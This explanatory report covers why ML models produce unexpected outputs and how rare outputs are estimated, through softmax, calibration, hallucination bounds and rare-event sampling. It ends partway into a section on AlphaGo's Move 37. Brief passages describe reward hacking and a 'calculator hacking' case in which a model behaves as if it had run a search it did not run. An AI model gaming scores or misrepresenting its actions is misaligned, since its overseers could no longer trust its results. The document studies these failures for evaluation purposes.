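# Unexpected outputs of machine learning models: how they arise, whether they show patterns people had missed, and how to review them

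## What makes a model's output unexpected?

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by fitting a program to examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. The fitted program is called a model. A language model continues a piece of text, a game-playing model chooses a move from a board position, and a medical model gives a diagnosis from a scan. Because nobody wrote the rules, nobody can consult them to predict what the model will do with a new case, and the results sometimes surprise the people who built it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such stories, including 16 that the scientists involved recounted for the collection. A few are about game strategies that professionals later adopted, and others are about programs that found a loophole in the scoring and never did the task.

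A reader's surprise is therefore poor evidence of whether an output is good. Some surprises result only from how a model picks its outputs, so this report explains that process first.

### From scores to one output

A language model builds its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives it, in slightly different letters, the formula is

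$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $t$ is the temperature, a setting that the people running the model can adjust.

Take three options, A, B and C, with scores of 5, 3 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1. They sum to 169.5, and dividing each by that sum gives the middle row here:

| Temperature | A (score 5) | B (score 3) | C (score 0) |
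|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |

The options' relative probabilities depend only on the gaps between their scores. Option A scores two points higher than option B, so at temperature 1 it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as B, whatever else is on the list. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, which raises option C's chance of being drawn from roughly 1 in 170 to 1 in 18 without any change to the model.

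A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities for everything it could output for one input, and the many outputs with very low probability make up the distribution's tail. To choose an output, software can take the top option every time or sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) says temperatures usually lie between 0 and 2, where 0 means always taking the top option. Even at temperature 1, sampling from the whole distribution can spoil a text because draws occasionally land in the tail. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) mentions the common remedy of cutting off the tail before sampling. An image classifier typically applies the same softmax just once and reports the top option.

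Over a whole text the probabilities multiply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, express the probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ as a product over its tokens, here $n$ of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. If every token in a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Any exact wording of a long answer is therefore improbable, even if the answer is ordinary.

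A reader cares about the probability of an answer's meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of that meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. To estimate the sum, they sample many answers at temperature 1, use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short form, and count how often each form appears.

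### Improbable to the model, surprising to people

"Unexpected" can mean two things here. An output can be improbable to the model, which is a fact about the output distribution, or it can surprise the people who read it, which is a fact about them. When reviewers speak of an unexpected output they nearly always mean the second, whatever probability the model gave it. The two senses cross, as these invented cases show:

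| | Unsurprising to people | Surprising to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable to the model** | Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris". | From thirty years of shipping records, a model forecasts in every run that a quiet port will jam in the second week of March. The harbour master has never noticed any such thing. |
| **Improbable to the model** | Asked to name a fruit, a model that nearly always answers "apple" answers "quince". | A recipe assistant running at a high temperature puts engine oil in a sponge cake. |

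The engine oil is a chance result of sampling, and another run would probably leave it out. The forecast about the port is more interesting for discovery because it comes back every time, so something in the records must be causing it. The cause might be a pattern that people had missed, or a data entry error, such as a clerk entering February's backlog in March.

Research on reading gives good evidence that models put high probability on things people don't expect. People read predictable words faster, and psychologists have used language models to estimate how predictable each word is. The usual measure is surprisal, $-\log_2 p$. In the example above, at temperature 1, option A has a surprisal of 0.2 bits and option C has one of 7.4 bits. For years, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*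 (Oh and Linzen, 2025) recounts how this reversed from around 2022, with better models matching reading times less well. Its example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which a large model readily completes with "Tupelo" but many readers cannot complete. A model such as Llama 3 trains on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has met at most about 100 million by the age of 12.

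Larger language models fit human reading times worse than smaller ones do, mostly on rare words. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, compared four families of models with four sets of reading times and split the words into fifths by frequency. The fit worsened most in the rarest fifth, where the larger models predicted words more accurately than a person would. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) summarizes later work in which the effect remained after researchers filtered the test texts out of the training data, so leaked test material doesn't explain it.

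The Tupelo fact, however, was already in encyclopedias. The reading studies show that models and people expect different things, but the difference they measure is largely in knowledge that somebody already had. They don't estimate how often a model's confident and surprising output is something nobody knew.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to propose hypotheses about real datasets and test them by writing code. Before and after each test, the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether the hypothesis was true, and they counted the result as a surprise if the model's average answer crossed 50%. People with graduate degrees in science and engineering also found 67% of these results surprising. When the researchers instead steered the search by asking the model whether a finding was surprising, the figure fell to 11%.

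A measured shift in a model's answers tracks human surprise fairly well, but the model's own judgment of what is surprising hardly tracks it at all. However, the search that produced the 67% figure looked for results that contradicted the model's predictions. It was not designed to find results that the model would have predicted and people would not, such as the port in March.

### Odd inputs and odd outputs

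An output may also look strange because the input is an edge case, meaning that it is unlike most of the training data. The technical literature calls such inputs "out-of-distribution". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines data in use as out-of-distribution if their joint distribution of inputs and correct answers differs from the one in training. Often only the distribution of inputs differs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast are unlike those in most of the training images.

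Edge-case inputs and tail outputs can occur separately. An ordinary question can draw a tail output by chance, while a model can assign nearly all the probability to one output for an edge-case input. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) warns that a model may return a high-confidence answer even when an image has lost the information that the task depends on. Lowering the temperature would not help in that case, because it would only make the same answer more likely.

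In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of input and output probability separately. They gave GPT-4 sentences in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The input always looked like gibberish, and the decoding rule was the same whatever the sentence said. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the hidden sentence was a probable piece of English and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Input probability had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into the cipher, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

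Here the correct answer is improbable to the model but wouldn't seem odd to a person who has the key. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that the pull towards likely text had weakened but was still present in OpenAI's o1, a model that works through intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek-R1, another such model, decoded a text of this kind correctly in a test described in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), but its intermediate steps repeatedly included the objection that the result "does not make sense in English". The systems tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as a guide to current ones.

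### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which the forecast was 30%.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then answers 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.10 and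 0, so the error is 0.05.

Language models that have been through only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, tend to be well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this is because training is designed to find easy improvements to a model's predictions, and correcting poor calibration is one of them. If a model is 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting a little probability away from the answers it rates most likely would improve its predictions. Their argument is part proof and part conjecture, but its predictions held up across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also implies that calibration holds for a particular population of questions, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be on a research question unlike any in that set.

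The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, and this worsens its calibration. One cause, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites from earlier work, is that the scoring models used in this stage give higher scores to confident answers, whether right or wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual queries before and after post-training. Before post-training, each model made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors. Afterwards, the models assigned probabilities of 95% or more to fabricated answers, and the calibration error of one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

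A model can therefore assign high probability to a false answer, and assistants do this often enough that a reader can't treat high probability as a sign of a real pattern. Readers usually don't see the probabilities. They see a tone of voice or a statement like "I am 80% sure", and either may be well or badly calibrated regardless of the model's underlying probabilities. Developers give readers little help in judging calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

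### Five explanations for a surprise

Suppose a chemist uses a model to rank ten thousand compounds by how likely each is to kill a certain bacterium, and the top-ranked compound is one no chemist would have tried. There are five possible explanations.

An unexpected output may be random error, either a low-probability sample or a guess that the training data gave no basis for. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in the autumn. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations, and one way to catch them is to repeat the question and check whether the answers differ. Agreement across runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because an overconfident model can repeat the same fabrication many times.

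The model may instead have found a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, a laboratory might have recorded the weights of its active compounds to three decimal places and those of its inactive compounds to two. A model that relied on the number of decimal places would give stable answers and score well on any further data from the same laboratory.

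An output can also be unexpected because the task is flawed. If the score rewards only killing bacteria, a compound that kills every living cell gets the highest possible score. Scoring well without doing what the designers intended is called reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the score itself is faulty from cases where the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or lacks a rule, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

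The compound may also be new to the chemist but not to the field, having been published decades ago in a journal she doesn't read. Something similar happened with M-FOS, a method for training agents to influence how their opponents learn. The agents arrived at "zero-determinant extortion", a way of playing repeated games that secures one player the larger share of the gains. Their designers had not expected this, though game theorists had described the strategy no more than a decade before. The agents had no access to the theorists' work, but a language model may well have trained on the old article about the compound, which makes it much harder to claim that the model rediscovered it independently.

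Finally, the compound may work for a reason that holds beyond the laboratory's records, and that nobody may have known. The usual example of such a discovery is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go. The move was so unconventional that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake.

More than one explanation can be true of the same output. The compound might kill the bacterium even though the model ranked it first because of its decimals. The chemist would then have found a drug without learning why it works.

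## How do unlikely outputs arise, and how often?

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability, including tokens that would make the sentence nonsensical. In practice, training leaves the probabilities of these tokens higher than they should be, though in principle it could make them negligible. The longer the output, the more likely it is to include at least one such token.

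### Why the tail is too heavy

For each token of real text, training penalizes a model by the token's surprisal, $-\log_2 p$. The penalty would be infinite if the model had given that token a probability of zero. Giving every token some probability avoids this and adds little to the penalty on other tokens. Suppose a model spreads 0.1% of its probability evenly over 49,000 tokens that never follow a certain phrase. Each of them gets a probability of about one in 49 million. The sensible tokens share the remaining 99.9%, which adds about 0.0014 bits to the penalty per token.

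A continuation that is missing from the training text may still occur later. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a smoothing distribution, which keeps the penalty finite when such a continuation appears. Smoothing is useful when a model has to score text that people wrote, but it does harm when software samples from the model, because some of the samples come from the smoothing distribution.

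That harm compounds with length. If 0.1% of the probability at each step lies on bad tokens, the chance of avoiding them for $n$ steps is $0.999^n$. The last column below shows the effect of removing 99% of the bad probability:

| Length of output | Chance of at least one bad token, at 0.1% per step | The same, at 0.001% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63.2% | 1.0% |
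| 5,000 tokens | 99.3% | 4.9% |

The calculation treats the steps as independent, which is a simplification. A bad token becomes part of the text the model continues, so one error can make another more likely.

Truncation rules remove the least probable tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 95%. If three tokens have probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, the top two together pass 95%, so the software drops the third and rescales the others to 88.1% and 11.9%. The number of tokens kept varies with the context, from perhaps one after "The capital of France is" to hundreds after "My favourite animal is the".

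Truncation removes low-ranked tokens whether they are nonsense or correct. Repeated sampling can't recover a correct token that was removed, because its probability is now zero.

### Errors that truncation leaves in place

Truncation works when each bad option is much less probable than the good ones. It fails when a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and has no information about it, because the model gives all 365 dates about the same probability and no cut-off can separate the right date from the others. Each wrong date is improbable on its own, but the answer is wrong 364 times in 365.

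Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors follow from ordinary training even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof relates generating text to a yes-or-no exam. They divide the plausible strings into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, with sizes $|V|$ and $|E|$. The task in each exam question is to tell whether a string is valid or an error. With probability 1/2, the string is drawn from the training text, which contains only valid strings. Otherwise, it is drawn from $E$, with each error equally likely.

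Any language model can be used to take the exam by answering "valid" if the model gives the string a probability above $1/|E|$, and "error" otherwise. The proof shows that wrong answers in the exam imply errors in the text the model generates.

If the rule classifies $m$ error strings as valid, it misclassifies a share $m/|E|$ of all the errors. The model gives each of these strings a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates them with a total probability of at least $m/|E|$. For example, if the rule misclassifies 10% of the errors, the model generates errors at least 10% of the time.

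The rule can also call valid strings errors, when the model gives them a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. If such strings make up a share $s$ of the training text, a calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output at or below that threshold. Very little of this output can be valid, because it includes at most $|V|$ valid strings, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, for a total of at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

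Each half of the exam counts for half the marks, so $s + m/|E|$ is twice the rate of wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues write as $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for "Is-It-Valid". Adding up the errors from both halves gives their result:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The calibration gap $\delta$ is the difference between the share of training text above the mark and the share of the model's output above it.

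The birthday case shows that the bound can be nearly exact. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error. The rule is therefore wrong on all the questions about valid strings and right on the rest, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half. With one valid date and no calibration gap, the bound is 1 − 1/364, which matches the true error rate of 364/365 when both are rounded to 99.73%.

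A calibrated model makes errors where its probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones. Correct spellings are easy to tell from incorrect ones, so models seldom misspell. When a fact follows no pattern, a model can't tell whether a statement about it is true unless the training text states the fact. Some failures have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, one, so Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task.

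For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, counting those that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of a model's error rate. The estimate uses Alan Turing's method for judging how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a log contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, 200 of which concern people mentioned only once. Turing's method gives an estimated 20% chance that the next mention will concern someone who isn't in the log. A model trained on the log has no basis for an answer about such a person, so Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to be wrong at least 20% of the time. Models rarely make errors on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

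The full statement has corrections that matter for small datasets. With $N$ training examples and a share $\mathrm{sr}$ of them seen once, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday. At a million examples the third term is about 0.12 and takes away more than half of the 20%. At a billion it is 0.005, and the bound stands at about 19%. The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other. It therefore doesn't apply to a quantity such as a boiling point, which a model might work out from related compounds without having seen it.

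A model can escape the bound if it is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its output is very different from the training text, so $\delta$ is large. Post-training could move a language model in that direction, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

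### Impossible and merely unusual

If a model has to give some probability to things that don't happen, it should ideally give less to impossible things than to unusual ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. Each comparison had 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. In every impossible sentence, a lifeless thing does something that only a living being can do. A model passed an item if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

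Earlier tests mostly compared impossible events with typical ones, such as a stamp discovering the cure for a disease and a doctor discovering it. A model can pass those tests by ranking the more typical event higher. Michaelov and colleagues also varied whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. In the hardest comparison, a car gets a parking ticket either from an explorer, which is odd but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible but related to cars. All 35 models scored at or below chance on this comparison, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

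The order of words in the tail thus depends heavily on their associations. In the hardest comparison, any probability cut-off that keeps the explorer also keeps the brake at least half the time. Low probability therefore doesn't show that an output is absurd, and absurd outputs aren't always the least probable.

The experiment covered one kind of impossibility and only models without post-training, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral. It measured the probabilities of sentences, which sampling draws on. A model may use its knowledge differently when it answers a question, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant would get the answer wrong if someone asked whether a brake can issue a ticket.

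### How seldom assistants leave the common answer

Assistants give improbable answers less often than the size of their output distributions' tails might suggest. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", running each prompt eight times per model at temperature 1. For that prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak", though any tree would have been correct. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

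Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain the pattern. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers to the prompt for a vegetable. If the same answers were drawn at random in proportion to their word frequency, the leading answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable data from people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. In open models with published checkpoints from the middle of post-training, the largest shift toward the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, when a model trains on example replies.

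When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Parikh also counted answers that no other model gave. Twenty-seven models produced none, while Phi-4, the most divergent model, produced them 32% of the time. Parikh checked a sample of 22 by hand and found that 15 were valid members of the category. The other seven were mostly words from outside the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

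The census measures choice among equally good answers, not how often models are wrong. But it does weaken the common check of asking several models and trusting what they agree on. These models agreed strongly even where no answer was better than another, so agreement can come from shared tendencies. Most of the leading answers remained when Parikh let the models reply freely, so the one-word format did not create them. The ranking of individual models, however, changed a good deal.

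Eight runs per prompt are also too few to reveal a rare answer. A model that output "oak" all eight times might still name another tree in as many as 31% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Counting rare outputs

An output with probability $p$ per query appears $pN$ times on average in $N$ queries. For example, a service that handles 100 million queries a day would produce a one-in-ten-million output about ten times a day.

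The same arithmetic shows how little a test proves when it finds no cases. The chance of seeing no case in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/N$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. After a million trials without a case, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million, which still allows up to 300 cases a day at the service above. This assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tester would recognize a case.

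Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the trials resemble real use as closely as possible in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from an existing OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's existing pre-release checks.

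The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale and were generally within a factor of two to five of each other. Where a rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It did not beat the simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, a test that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. Many rates had hardly changed.

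The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

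Even a more accurate simulation would be limited by its sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure.

Extrapolation is one way to estimate risk beyond the sample size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that starts from each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the query produces the behaviour under repeated sampling. The method then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries.

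Suppose that the highest elicitation probability among 100 test queries is one in a million. Among 1,000 queries it is one in 100,000, and among 10,000 it is one in 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest among a million queries will be one in 100, and the behaviour will soon appear in practice. A tester can therefore detect a growing risk before seeing any failures. The forecast depends on the trend holding beyond the tested range and on real queries being like the test queries.

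### Sampling where the failures are

Williams and colleagues also suggest that future versions of their simulation favour the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose a model prints an insult if and only if the prompt contains a certain misspelling, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A tester could write prompts so that half of them contain the misspelling, then weight each insult by the real frequency divided by the artificial one, 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. Half of the prompts produce an insult and the rest count as zero, so the average over all prompts is 0.000001, the true rate.

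Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the general rule as

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where $p$ is the real distribution of inputs, $q$ is the artificial one, $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $t$ is the output of interest. The last factor is 1 if the model produces $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model always outputs its top token here, so all the chance comes from the inputs.

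Finding a good $q$ is hard, since a tester seldom knows about the misspelling in advance. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how much a change to each input token would raise the target's score. One of their methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The tests used three very small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. Each combination of model and distribution had 256 target tokens, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the targets even once. For comparison, the true probabilities were estimated from about 4.3 billion runs. Even these estimates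 are imprecise for the rarest targets, because a one-in-a-billion target would appear only about four times.

Importance sampling generally gave the best estimates, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the output, or the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried working from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce an output. Their main method of this kind splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the output even if no real sample did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

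Both approaches need an exact description of the input distribution or access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial system has neither.

### Reaching the tail in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It adapts a technique that engineers use to estimate small probabilities of failure. The method splits a very rare event into a chain of events, each fairly common once the one before it has happened.

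RareTrap was used to study replies that run on far too long and replies that repeat themselves. It begins with 1,000 random prompts and ranks the replies by severity, such as length. The worst tenth of the replies sets a threshold. The software then makes small random changes to the prompts that produced those replies, and keeps a change only if the new reply still passes the threshold. After 900 new trials, it has 1,000 prompts that all lead to fairly severe replies. It repeats the ranking and changes until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target severity.

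For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with a target of 6,000 tokens, the run went like this:

| Stage | Prompts in the sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All random prompts | The longest tenth of replies had at least 492 tokens |
| 2 | Prompts with replies of at least 492 tokens | The longest tenth had at least 1,022 |
| 3 | Prompts with replies of at least 1,022 tokens | The longest tenth had at least 2,243 |
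| 4 | Prompts with replies of at least 2,243 tokens | 23.3% reached 6,000 |

The estimate is the product of the four shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 0.000233. In general, a run with $m$ stages, $N$ prompts per stage and $n$ hits in the last one gives

$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times \frac{n}{N}$$

With a fifth stage in which 40% of the prompts hit the target, the estimate would be $0.1^4 \times 0.4 = 0.00004$, or one in 25,000. That run would take 4,600 trials. Ordinary sampling with the same number of trials would produce 0.18 cases on average, so most likely none.

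All these figures depend on what "random prompt" means. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a second model, the surrogate, to convert them into a string of 40 tokens. The surrogate's internal map of token meanings determines which tokens come up. The procedure doesn't imitate what users write, and Eshra and colleagues call the resulting probabilities "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The probabilities also vary greatly with the surrogate. The open model GPT-OSS-20B produced at least 20,000 tokens in response to 30.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but only 1.8% when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, an open model from NVIDIA, the same change of surrogate lowered the figure from 54.5% to 0.9%.

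Estimates made with the same surrogate can be compared across models. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past the limit on all 200 prompts it received. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

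Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases where the event was common enough for both methods to measure. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs lay within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. No estimate in their main results needed more than four stages. Replies with tied scores can bias the result.

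The figures for commercial models need extra caution. The method's theory assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, which was true of the open models in the study. The commercial models ran with their providers' normal random sampling, so a prompt could pass a threshold by luck. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the fourth stage it blocked about 30%, because the search had moved toward prompts that got through.

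### Scoring the estimates

Comparing the methods requires a way to score their estimates, and the obvious scores work poorly for such small probabilities. If the true rate $r$ is one in a million, the squared error $(\hat{r} - r)^2$ of an estimate $\hat{r}$ hardly distinguishes an estimate that is ten times too low from an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, $r/\hat{r} - \ln(r/\hat{r}) - 1$, which depends only on the ratio between the true rate and the estimate. This loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have outside an experiment.

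Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. In slightly different letters, it is

$$\int_{r}^{\hat{r}} (t - r)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the infinity. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at $\alpha = 1.5$, and higher values penalize underestimates more. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to the Itakura–Saito loss. When Parulekar and Liu average over many targets, they also multiply each target's loss by a weight, usually $r^{\alpha-2}$, so that being wrong by a factor of ten gets about the same penalty whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

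For a true rate of one in a million, the scores work out as follows, with the value of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu used for $\alpha = 1.5$:

| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Proposed score, $\alpha$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in a million | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| One in ten million | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | Infinite | About 1,065 |

The estimate of zero has a much smaller squared error than the one that is ten times too high. A safety team would prefer the high estimate, though, because an estimate of zero suggests there is nothing to look for.

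Parulekar and Liu then compared methods on Wu and Hilton's small models and input distributions, adding their own method, which proceeds in stages like RareTrap but works on the model's activations. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The ranking of the two activation methods depended on $\alpha$. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while a team that needs to avoid many false alarms may prefer the less biased one.

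## Can an improbable output be the right one?

Testers look for rare outputs mainly because some do harm, but a rare output can also be the best one. One likely example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016.

### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as a search program combined with two neural networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, and the value network predicts the winner from a position.

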